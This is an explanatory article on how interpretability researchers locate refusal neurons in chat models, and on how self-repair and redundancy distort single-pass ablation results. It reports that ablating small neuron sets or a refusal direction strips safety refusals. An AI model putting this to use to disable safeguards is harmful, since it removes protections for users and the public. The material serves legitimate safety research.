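# Locating refusal neurons by repeated ablation when models compensate for what is removed

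## Refusal neurons and what an ablation can show

Developers train chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Since early 2024, researchers in interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation, have asked which parts of a model produce those refusals, and some have studied single neurons. A refusal neuron, which several papers call a "safety neuron", is one whose activation causally raises the chance that the model refuses a harmful request. To test for one, researchers silence a neuron, run the model on harmful requests again, and check whether it refuses less. The result is hard to interpret when other parts of the model compensate for what was silenced.

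### The parts of the model

A language model of the transformer type splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what layer $l$ does at position $i$ as two additions:

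$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention block reads the streams at all positions up to $i$, so it can carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. It consists of several parallel attention heads, each with its own weights for where to look and what to copy. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, reads only its own position. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) argues that an MLP neuron therefore cannot compare tokens or pick out the harmful one, and can only transform a safety signal that is already in the stream. This is slightly too strong, since an MLP neuron can respond to a harmful word at that word's own position. But the argument explains why attention and MLP neurons may play different parts in a refusal.

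After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Every block adds its output to the same stream vector, and each later block takes the total as its input, so removing one contribution changes the input to everything downstream.

Most recent open models use a gated MLP. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, give its formula as

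$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Two matrices, "gate" and "up", each project the vector to a larger number of channels. The activation function $\sigma$ is applied to the gate channels, and $\odot$ multiplies the two branches channel by channel, so each gate channel scales the matching up channel. The "down" matrix then projects the result back to the width of the residual stream.

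The word "neuron" has no settled meaning. Chen and colleagues use it for the product of a gate channel and an up channel, just before the down matrix. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, count those two channels as separate neurons. They define a neuron as a triple $(l, c, i)$ of layer, component and channel, where the component is the MLP gate, the MLP up branch, the MLP output or the attention output. Each triple identifies one number that changes with the input. This definition gives around a million candidates, and Li and colleagues read each one at the last token of the input, just before the model begins its answer.

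A vision-language model (the VLM of Li's title) takes images as well as text. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) describes two such models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. In both, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a connecting module converts these into a form the language model can take in. This module is a simple projector in LLaVA and a more elaborate Q-Former in InstructBLIP. Image and text tokens then pass in one sequence through the same decoder, the network that generates the reply. A decoder neuron therefore has an activation for a photograph as well as for a sentence, and the same ablation applies to both. Li and colleagues study six models made by adding a vision encoder to a finished language model and four that were multimodal from the start.

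### Refusal as something to measure

A refusal is a response that declines a request, and researchers count refusals in different ways. Arditi and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They note that phrase matching does not show whether a response is coherent or harmful, so they also run a safety classifier on the responses. Li and colleagues have a second language model judge each response.

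Both methods need a full response for every prompt, which is too slow for testing thousands of neurons. For that stage Li and colleagues use a refusal score, the probability that the first generated token begins a standard refusal phrase:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(q) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{K}} \mathrm{softmax}(f_\theta(q))_t$$

Here $q$ is the harmful request, $f_\theta(q)$ the model's logits for the first token of its response, and $\mathcal{K}$ the set of tokens that open 17 refusal templates. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) uses a similar measure, the gap between the average logit of refusing openers ("Sorry") and that of complying ones ("Sure"). The sign of the gap matched the response that followed on 94–100% of harmful prompts in three model families.

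Phrase matching is a less reliable measure of refusal in ablated models than in intact ones, because an ablation can remove the usual wording and leave the unwillingness in place. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), ablating one group of internal features in a Gemma model cut the phrase-matched refusal rate on prompts about the model itself from 100% to 35%. When a judge model classified the same responses, the change was mostly in manner. Formal refusals fell from 65% to 40%, and polite deflections rose from 35% to 50%.

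### What an ablation does

To ablate a neuron is to replace its activation with a value that does not carry its usual signal, and then to run the rest of the model. The replacement value can be zero, an average, or the neuron's value on some other input, and the choice affects the result. The researcher runs a harmful prompt and records the refusal score, runs it again with that one number overwritten, and takes the difference:

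$$\Delta P_n(q) = P_{\text{refuse}}^{\text{clean}}(q) - P_{\text{refuse}}^{\text{ablated}}(q)$$

A positive value, averaged over many prompts, means that the neuron's usual signal was pushing towards refusal.

Single-pass ablation tests each component once, in the otherwise intact model, while joint ablation silences several at the same time. If neurons acted independently, the joint effect would equal the sum of the single effects, and there would be no need to run both. Liu and colleagues checked this on 105 pairs of neurons in four models. In Qwen3-4B, among neurons with a measurable individual effect, the joint effect differed from the sum by about 2% on average. They add that the check cannot rule out interactions between neurons whose individual effects are too small to distinguish from noise. It could therefore miss a neuron that matters only after another is removed.

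### Correlated, necessary, sufficient

People who speak of "the neurons behind refusal" may mean any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a neuron correlates with refusal, meaning that its activation differs between harmful requests the model declines and harmless ones it answers. Such neurons are very common. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head in Llama2-7B-chat, and over half of these classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the top-scoring heads weakened refusal less than removing weights chosen by other means. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, and a component can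 track those differences without contributing to refusal.

Ablation tests whether a signal is necessary for refusal by removing it and checking whether refusal falls. A fall is weak evidence unless the model still answers ordinary prompts normally, because ablation can also stop the model from answering anything. Lu and colleagues found that masking as few as four neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B left it producing repetition or nothing at all. Liu and colleagues ablated 50 neurons that were necessary for a refusal template but apparently not for refusal itself. The format of the response changed on 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but only three responses complied, all with disclaimers.

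To show that neurons are sufficient for refusal, researchers do the reverse of ablation and add the signal where it is missing. Liu and colleagues take the neurons' activations from a harmful prompt, insert them while the model processes a benign one, and check whether the model refuses.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two toy circuits to show that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. In the first, the output requires both components A and B. Removing either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, but restoring only one does not bring it back. In the second, either A or B is enough. Restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but removing one changes nothing because the other is still there. An experimenter who only ablates would find both components in the first circuit and miss both in the second. The textbook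 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls for several kinds of evidence: restoring a state brings the behaviour back, ablating it destroys the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples. It also lists redundant circuits among the main risks.

### How refusal came to look localised

Four papers did most to establish the idea that refusal lives in a small part of the model.

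In February 2024, Wei and colleagues scored the individual weights of two Llama-2 chat models by their importance for safe responses and, separately, for ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary instructions. With less than 3% of weights removed, the models complied with nearly all harmful requests, while average accuracy on six standard tasks stayed above 0.5 (the intact 7B model scores 0.58). When they removed the top safety weights without sparing those that also ranked high for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 0.35, so some of the lost refusal in that case may have come from general damage to the model.

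In June of that year Chen and colleagues compared three 7B models before and after safety training and ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations had changed. They then ran the model without safety training and, at every generated token, copied in the top neurons' activations from the safety-trained version. About 20,000 neurons were enough to recover over 90% of its safety performance, as scored by a separate model. The same number of random neurons, matched layer by layer, had no effect. The 20,000 neurons make up 5.7%, 4.4% and 2.9% of the neurons in Llama2, Mistral and Gemma, and the paper's later NeurIPS version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, still gives the figure as about 5%. This is evidence that the neurons are sufficient to restore most of the safety performance, but it does not show how much refusal the safety-trained model would lose without them. Lu and colleagues'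 summary, that 5% of neurons are "responsible for" 90% of safety performance, makes them sound necessary as well.

Arditi and colleagues, also in June 2024, studied a direction rather than individual neurons. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, they took the average difference between residual-stream activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which gives a single direction in each model. Erasing it from the stream sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, which they take as evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the benefits of yoga, which they take as evidence that it is sufficient. But a direction is a pattern across all channels, and many neurons may write along it. Because the erasure covered every layer and position, it would also have removed anything a backup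 component wrote along the same direction, which ablating a single neuron would not do. Later work has questioned whether there is only one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions across 11 sets of refusals, and *Minionese* (2026), summarising research since Arditi, describes families of directions that can each mediate refusal.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, report that safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters. They counted a neuron as a safety neuron if removing it noticeably changed the model's internal representation on every harmful query in their set. Deactivating safety neurons together, about 0.5% of all neurons, raised the average rate of harmful responses in Llama2-7B-Chat from 4.2% to 87.2%, with little loss on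 general tasks. The rate was 6.0% when they deactivated random neurons instead. In that model, 77% of the safety neurons belonged to attention, and deactivating those in the first ten layers nearly ended refusal.

Other studies give little support to the location Zhao reported. *Tripwire* (2026) finds safety neurons concentrated in the middle and upper layers of three models, with almost none in the early layers, and Li and colleagues find the ones for text mostly in the MLP gates of middle layers. Zhao's selection rule may explain part of the disagreement, because it selects neurons by how much they change an internal representation, whether or not the change is related to refusal.

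The percentages are no easier to reconcile, because the papers count different things.

| Work | One unit | Reported size | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | a single entry in a weight matrix | about 3% | set to zero |
| Wei and colleagues | a rank (one component of a weight matrix) | about 2.5% | removed |
| Chen and colleagues | an MLP channel before the down matrix | 2.9–5.7% | activations copied in from a safety-trained model |
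| Zhao and colleagues | a row or column of a weight matrix, attention included | under 1% | set to zero |
| Arditi and colleagues | a direction in the residual stream | one | erased or added |

Ranking these figures to see who has localised refusal most tightly makes no sense, because they count different units. Chen's 5.7% of Llama2-7B is 20,000 of some 350,000 neurons, while Wei's 3% of a model the same size is roughly 200 million weights. The smaller percentage therefore covers about ten thousand times as many units. Counts of rows and columns can also include the same effect three times, since zeroing a channel's gate row, up row or down column in a gated MLP removes the same contribution to the output.

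These results all come from acting on a whole set of neurons, or on a direction that many neurons share, so they don't show what a particular neuron contributes. The obvious way to test that is to ablate the neuron alone. In an invented example, either of two neurons, A and B, can sustain refusal. The intact model has a refusal score of 0.95. With A ablated, B compensates (an instance of self-repair) and the score is 0.93. With B ablated it is 0.94, and with both ablated it is 0.30. A single pass that ablates one neuron at a time therefore finds effects of only 0.02 and 0.01, which could be mistaken for noise, and both neurons are excluded from the list of refusal neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in a real circuit, where attention heads known to matter look less important under ablation because backup heads compensate. A small drop in refusal therefore does not show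 that the ablated neuron was unimportant, since it may have carried most of the refusal in the intact model.

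## How a model compensates when a part is removed

Interpretability researchers first traced self-repair in detail in a small model doing a simple task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". This study and those that built on it examined how models predict the next token, such as a name, fact or ordinary word, and none tested refusal. A refusal score is also a next-token probability, and the model computes it with the same final steps, so some of the arithmetic below also applies to refusal. Only experiments on refusal can show whether it has spare components of its own.

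### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues scored the model by its margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. The resulting shift in the margin approximates the head's direct effect, which is what a component adds to an output score, excluding its influence on later components. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which includes how later components respond.

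Three heads in the later layers had large positive direct effects. From the last position in the sentence, they attend mainly to the correct name, and they copy whatever they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Earlier heads detect that "John" has already appeared twice and turn the name movers' attention away from that name. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

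Most kinds of head in the circuit came in several copies, so the researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. They replaced each head's output with its average over the sentences with unrelated names, which removes the identity of the name but keeps the grammar. The margin fell by only 5%. They ran path patching again in the ablated model and found a new group of heads writing the correct name to the output. They took the eight with the strongest direct effect and called them backup name movers. Later work calls the three original heads primaries, meaning components that carry the behaviour in the intact model. A backup has little effect in the intact model and more once a primary is removed.

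Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first mention of the wrong name, and one seems to track the subject of each clause. Wang and colleagues chose the eight by how much they affected the output after the ablation, so calling them backups does not imply that they work in the same way as the heads they replace.

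Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this hand-off more closely, in the course of developing a method for finding backups. In their runs, removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The ablation therefore shows a loss of 0.28, although the backups supplied an extra 1.11. If nothing else in the model had changed, the three name movers must have been contributing about 1.39, five times what the ablation suggests. (The 11% drop here is larger than the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported, but the intact margins differ too, so the two set-ups were not identical.)

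A rise in the backups' contribution could accompany the repair without causing it. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers and then holding the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The margin dropped by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups caused some of the repair. This drop was only about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained, perhaps because other components adjusted when the backups could not. The backups also contributed more as the researchers removed more name movers, while randomly chosen heads stayed flat. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This real circuit therefore behaves like the invented example of neurons A and B, in which two small separate effects hid a large joint one.

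Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit was incomplete even with the backups included. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets for which the two margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact margin. The model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP after the first layer, but it failed when they removed all of them. This fits redundancy among the MLPs, but it would also happen if each removal did a little damage that added up.

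### The Hydra effect in a larger model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For every attention layer and every MLP layer, they computed the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. To get the direct effect, they passed the layer's output straight through the model's final output step. To get the total effect, they used resample ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

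McGrath and colleagues found that, at most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes what the layer adds to the answer and should also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

To see why, they recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle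 of the network, where compensation was strongest.

After ablations in earlier layers, more of the compensation came from attention, while after an ablation at layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs. At layer 23, the compensation was close to a linear function of the ablated layer's direct effect, which explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. Ablating early layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect, because they affect the output through later layers.

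The study also tested Wang and colleagues' suspicion that models compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla 7B without any dropout, and the model still compensated, so dropout is not the cause in that model. Dropout might still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it.

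McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while trying to automate ablation studies, when they examined how repeated ablations change the computation. They warn that a procedure that picks its next target by total effect uses a measure that does not fully reflect the intact network. They expect the procedure to have some signal left, because compensation is usually incomplete. They also note that it is unclear which layer is responsible for an answer when one layer supplies it in the intact model and another supplies it after an ablation, a problem that refusal researchers share.

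### A measure of self-repair

Whole layers are a crude unit, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They define the self-repair that follows an ablation as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

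where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If no later component responded, the two changes would be equal and the difference would be zero. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. They replace its output with its output on unrelated text, which adds almost nothing to that token, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. The logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and later computation has made up three fifths of the loss.

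The value can also be negative. For a head with a positive direct effect, this means the ablation caused a larger drop than the head's own contribution accounts for. Rushing and Nanda treat this as later components breaking and leave it out of their study.

Across a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training text, many heads in the later layers showed partial self-repair on average, so ablating one still lowered the correct logit by a small but noticeable amount. Results varied widely between tokens. Ablating the same head could remove nearly all of its contribution at one token, while at another the model overcompensated and predicted better without it. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. The near-linear relation that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23 therefore does not hold for single heads on general text. Nor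 can researchers correct an ablation result by a standard factor, for instance by assuming that 70% of the true effect is hidden.

Rushing and Nanda are somewhat reassured because a few components matter far more than the rest. Even a large percentage reduction in the measured effect of these components should usually leave them at the top of a ranking. Components near the cut-off are more likely to land on the wrong side of it, particularly when later parts of the model compensate for the removal of some more than others. A search for refusal neurons faces this risk because it has to set a cut-off somewhere among thousands of small effects.

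Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the measure covers only the repair of direct effects. If a middle-layer neuron affects refusal only by changing what later layers compute, its direct effect is zero. The formula then returns the whole change in the logit, which combines the loss of the neuron's influence with any compensation for it. Li and colleagues found most refusal neurons for text in the middle layers, so the formula may be of little use for many of them.

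### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the output matrix turns the residual stream into logits, most transformers apply a normalisation step (LayerNorm, or the similar RMSNorm in Llama) that divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. If an ablation makes the stream shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

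Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for the simplest case, a head in the last layer with nothing after it except the normalisation. Let $r$ be the final stream, $S$ the number the model divides by, and $L$ the direction that reads off the logit of the correct token. Then

$$\text{logit} = \frac{r \cdot L}{S}$$

The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta H$, so the stream becomes $r + \Delta H$ and the divisor becomes $S'$. The new logit is

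$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta H)\cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\cdot\frac{r\cdot L}{S} + \frac{S}{S'}\cdot\frac{\Delta H\cdot L}{S}$$

The first fraction containing $L$ is the old logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

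The first term is the change from rescaling the original logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly enlarged by the same rescaling. For a correct token with a logit of 15, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, and a change in direct effect of −0.5, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit changes by −0.21. Self-repair is −0.21 + 0.50 = 0.29. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the full logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution.

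The stream tends to shrink under ablation because components often write in similar directions. The output of a head that strongly predicts the right token usually points the same way as much of the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this on one head in Pythia-160M, at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zero. They also found a last-layer head for which zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been helping to raise it.

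Rescaling widens the logit gaps between tokens, and these gaps determine the tokens' probabilities. With a ratio of 1.02, a 10-logit lead grows by 0.2. A refusal score would change in the same way. If "Sorry" is far ahead of "Sure" in the intact model, an ablation that shortens the stream slightly increases that lead while removing the neuron's contribution. A single neuron usually changes the stream's length less than an attention head does, so this offset may be small when researchers ablate one neuron and larger when they ablate many together.

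Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling, one part of self-repair, offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They warn against taking the number literally and offer it as a sign that the mechanism exists and matters. They calculated the offset as a fraction of the direct effect at each token, kept only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, and capped each fraction between 0 and 100% before averaging. Without those steps, some fractions are so extreme that the average is meaningless. Because of the cap, the average could also be 30% if rescaling more than offset the head's direct effect in 30% of cases and did little in the others.

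Newer studies found a smaller role for rescaling. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, examined how four instruction-tuned models judge statements true or false, and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited. This does not directly contradict the earlier percentage, which is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, whereas the 4.5% is a share of the compensation from particular later components. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues repeated their name-mover experiment with the normalisation divisors held at their intact values. The backups kept about 80% of the growth in importance that had identified them as backups. Rescaling therefore accounts for little of that growth, but it is still an easy explanation to rule out before reporting a new backup.

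### Parts that push back

The late MLPs in Chinchilla opposed the model's preferred answer, and opposed it less when an upstream layer stopped promoting it. McGrath and colleagues call the opposition erasure, and Rushing and Nanda call its reduction anti-erasure. In their example, an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$, leaving a net gain of $0.3x$. The early component's direct effect is $x$. If ablating it also brings the later component's output to zero, the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the formula gives a self-repair of $0.7x$ even though the later component has not taken over the early one's role. The later component is a counterweight, a part that already opposes another in the intact model and opposes it less when that part's signal is removed. Erasure requires a causal link between the two. If a third component drove both, removing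 the early one would leave the opposition in place.

The definition doesn't distinguish counterweights from backups, since both raise the logit after another part is ablated. An experimenter can tell them apart by ablating each in the intact model. Ablating a counterweight tends to raise the score, while ablating a backup changes it little. Ahmad and colleagues claim that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already present in the intact model.

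Rushing and Nanda traced anti-erasure to single neurons. They ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron in that layer that compensated most for the ablation at each token. Typically, this neuron had been lowering the correct logit and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, where the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

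Besides the few strong neurons, Rushing and Nanda suspect that roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer also change a little, some upwards and some downwards, and that these changes largely cancel out. The strong neurons also differ from prompt to prompt. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most at each token for the Pythia-160M head, no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists. If refusal behaves similarly, a neuron could compensate strongly on some harmful requests and still look unimportant when a researcher averages over all of them.

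Attention heads can be counterweights too, and in one case researchers have worked out why. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small across general text and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words already in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This mechanism, called copy suppression, explains about 77% of the head's effect on the model's output.

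Copy suppression produces self-repair without any mechanism dedicated to repair. On the indirect-object task, the name movers copy "Mary" to the output, and the negative heads partly suppress it. Ablating the name movers leaves less of that prediction to suppress, so the negative heads subtract less. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, added up the changes in the later components' contributions to the margin, and attributed 39% of the total to the two negative heads.

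Much of the rest came from backup heads, which respond to name movers in the opposite way from negative heads. When a name mover predicts a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backups attend to it less. Without the name movers, the negative heads suppress the name less and the backups copy it more. The two kinds of head also respond to different signals. When McDougall and colleagues removed the component of the name movers' output that directly represents the predicted name, most backup heads hardly changed. The backups must be responding to something else in the output, which the study did not identify.

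Parts that push against a behaviour can also compensate for one another. When the first of the two negative heads suppresses a word, the model predicts that word less strongly, so the second head suppresses it less. If a researcher ablates the first head, the second suppresses the word more. Ablation can therefore understate the importance of parts that push against a behaviour, as well as parts that produce it.

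McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. Unlike GPT-2, these models also use separate matrices for reading in tokens and producing logits, so the comparison does not show which difference weakened copy suppression.

### Why a model would compensate at all

Nobody ablates a model's components in normal use, so the ability to compensate for ablation seems to have no use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks a component, as a kind of natural dropout, and that networks that tolerate this learn better. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair serves a purpose, but gave up that assumption when they found the rescaling effect, which is a side effect of normalisation. Ablation can also put a model into internal states that no input would produce, and some apparent repair may just be odd behaviour in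 those states.

Under the broader iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional version of the final prediction, and each layer reduces its remaining error. Several heads in different layers can do the same job. An early component writes a signal that the job needs doing, the first capable head does it, and that head's output also signals that the job is done. If a researcher ablates the first head, the original signal stays in the stream and a later head responds to it. Self-repair would then result from the way layers ordinarily divide the work.

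Several findings support this. Other researchers have shown that a transformer's prediction often forms gradually over its layers, so a rough version can be read before the last layer. On more general text than the indirect-object sentences, the backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model, so they have a use even when nothing is removed. Rushing and Nanda also fed the residual stream that the name movers read to the backups, which sit in later layers, and the backups started to move names. Both groups of heads seem to respond to the same signal. Some heads also react to their own output. When the researchers added the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium back into its input, the head contributed less, and the reduction grew with the amount they added, as one would expect if the output signalled that the task was complete.

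Other findings do not fit this explanation well. Some heads contribute more when they receive their own output, and others show a mixture of the two responses. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that later components do not seem to compensate for the loss of two common kinds of head, previous-token heads (which attend to the previous token) and induction heads (which continue a sequence from earlier in the text). The circuit for indirect objects also contains heads that do one specific step for the heads after them, such as steering the name movers away from the repeated name, and such a chain is hard to repeat in every layer. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs may be so basic that a model gives them dedicated heads, and others too complex or demanding for several heads to attempt in turn. If that is right, the amount of compensation depends on the behaviour, and the figures for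 names and facts cannot be used to predict how much of a refusal would survive an ablation.

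## What a single pass of ablation misses

What a single pass of ablation shows about a neuron's importance depends on how its signal combines with the signals of other neurons. Two neurons are enough to illustrate the main possibilities.

### Three ways two neurons can combine

Suppose a model's refusal score is 0.95 with neurons A and B intact and 0.10 with both ablated, so their joint effect is 0.85. The three invented cases below share these two scores and differ only in the score when only one neuron is ablated.

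| | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, both intact | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Score, A ablated | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Score, B ablated | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Score, both ablated | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Single effects of A and B | 0 and 0 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.50 and 0.35 |
| Sum of single effects | 0 | 1.70 | 0.85 |

In the OR case, neurons A and B are interchangeable, as in the earlier example, but each now compensates fully for the other. A single pass produces two false negatives and also gets the ranking wrong. If ablating a third neuron reduces refusal by 0.03, that neuron ranks above both A and B, although A and B together account for almost all of the refusal.

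In the AND case, refusal needs both neurons, and a single pass finds both. Their individual effects sum to 1.70, which is twice the joint effect and more than the whole refusal score, so a researcher would be wrong to read them as shares of refusal. The matching gate and up channels of a gated MLP are such a pair, so a study that treats them as separate neurons counts one contribution twice. The single effects sum to the joint effect only in the additive case.

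Double counting also occurs with groups of components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) separately ablated five induction heads, the rest of the community of heads they belonged to, and the whole community. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of ablating the two parts added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole community.

The word "redundant" can be misleading here, because some papers use it for the opposite of the OR pattern. In a study of sycophancy, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated pairs of attention heads and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. Ablating one pair together produced a shift of 0.004, while the shifts from ablating each head alone summed to 0.019. The paper labels such pairs "strongly redundant" and calls the heads backups for each other. But when heads back each other up in an OR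 arrangement, ablating both has a larger effect than the sum of the single ablations. A joint effect this small means the second ablation partly undid the change made by the first, so the label alone is no reason to think that either head can replace the other.

The refusal score can also create an apparent OR case. Suppose that only "Sorry" and "Sure" are possible first tokens, and that A and B each contribute 3 logits to a 6-logit lead for "Sorry". The refusal score is 0.998 with both neurons intact, 0.953 with either one ablated and 0.500 with both ablated. Ablating one neuron therefore lowers the score by about 0.045 and ablating both lowers it by 0.498, even though their logit contributions add exactly. A researcher who records the logit gap as well as the refusal score can tell this apart from compensation inside the model.

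### Restoring a neuron instead of removing it

Restoring a signal reveals the OR case, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits. With both neurons ablated, the score is 0.10, and restoring either neuron's normal activation raises it to 0.95, a gain of 0.85. Researchers call this denoising, and they call removing a signal from an intact run noising. But denoising misses the AND case, where restoring A alone leaves the score at 0.10. In the additive case, both methods measure an effect of 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B.

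Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply this reasoning to whole circuits. They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied safety neurons. They treat a component that receives several signals as a logic gate, and argue that noising and denoising both recover additive gates completely, but that only noising does so for AND gates and only denoising for OR gates. Their argument assumes that the receiving component connects directly to the output.

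Running both searches therefore sorts the connections by gate type. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find are additive. To check this in GPT-2 small, the researchers removed one or two connections into the same component and repeated the test 30 times per component. Removing one connection into an OR gate barely changed the output. For AND gates, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two, and for additive gates, removing two changed it much more than removing one. The sorting works only if the two searches keep similar numbers of connections. If the noising search keeps far more, some of its additive connections are mislabelled as AND.

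In the circuit for identifying indirect objects, nearly all the OR gates joined components with the same function, while AND gates joined components with different functions. If refusal follows the same pattern, the most likely backups for a refusal neuron are neurons that have a similar function.

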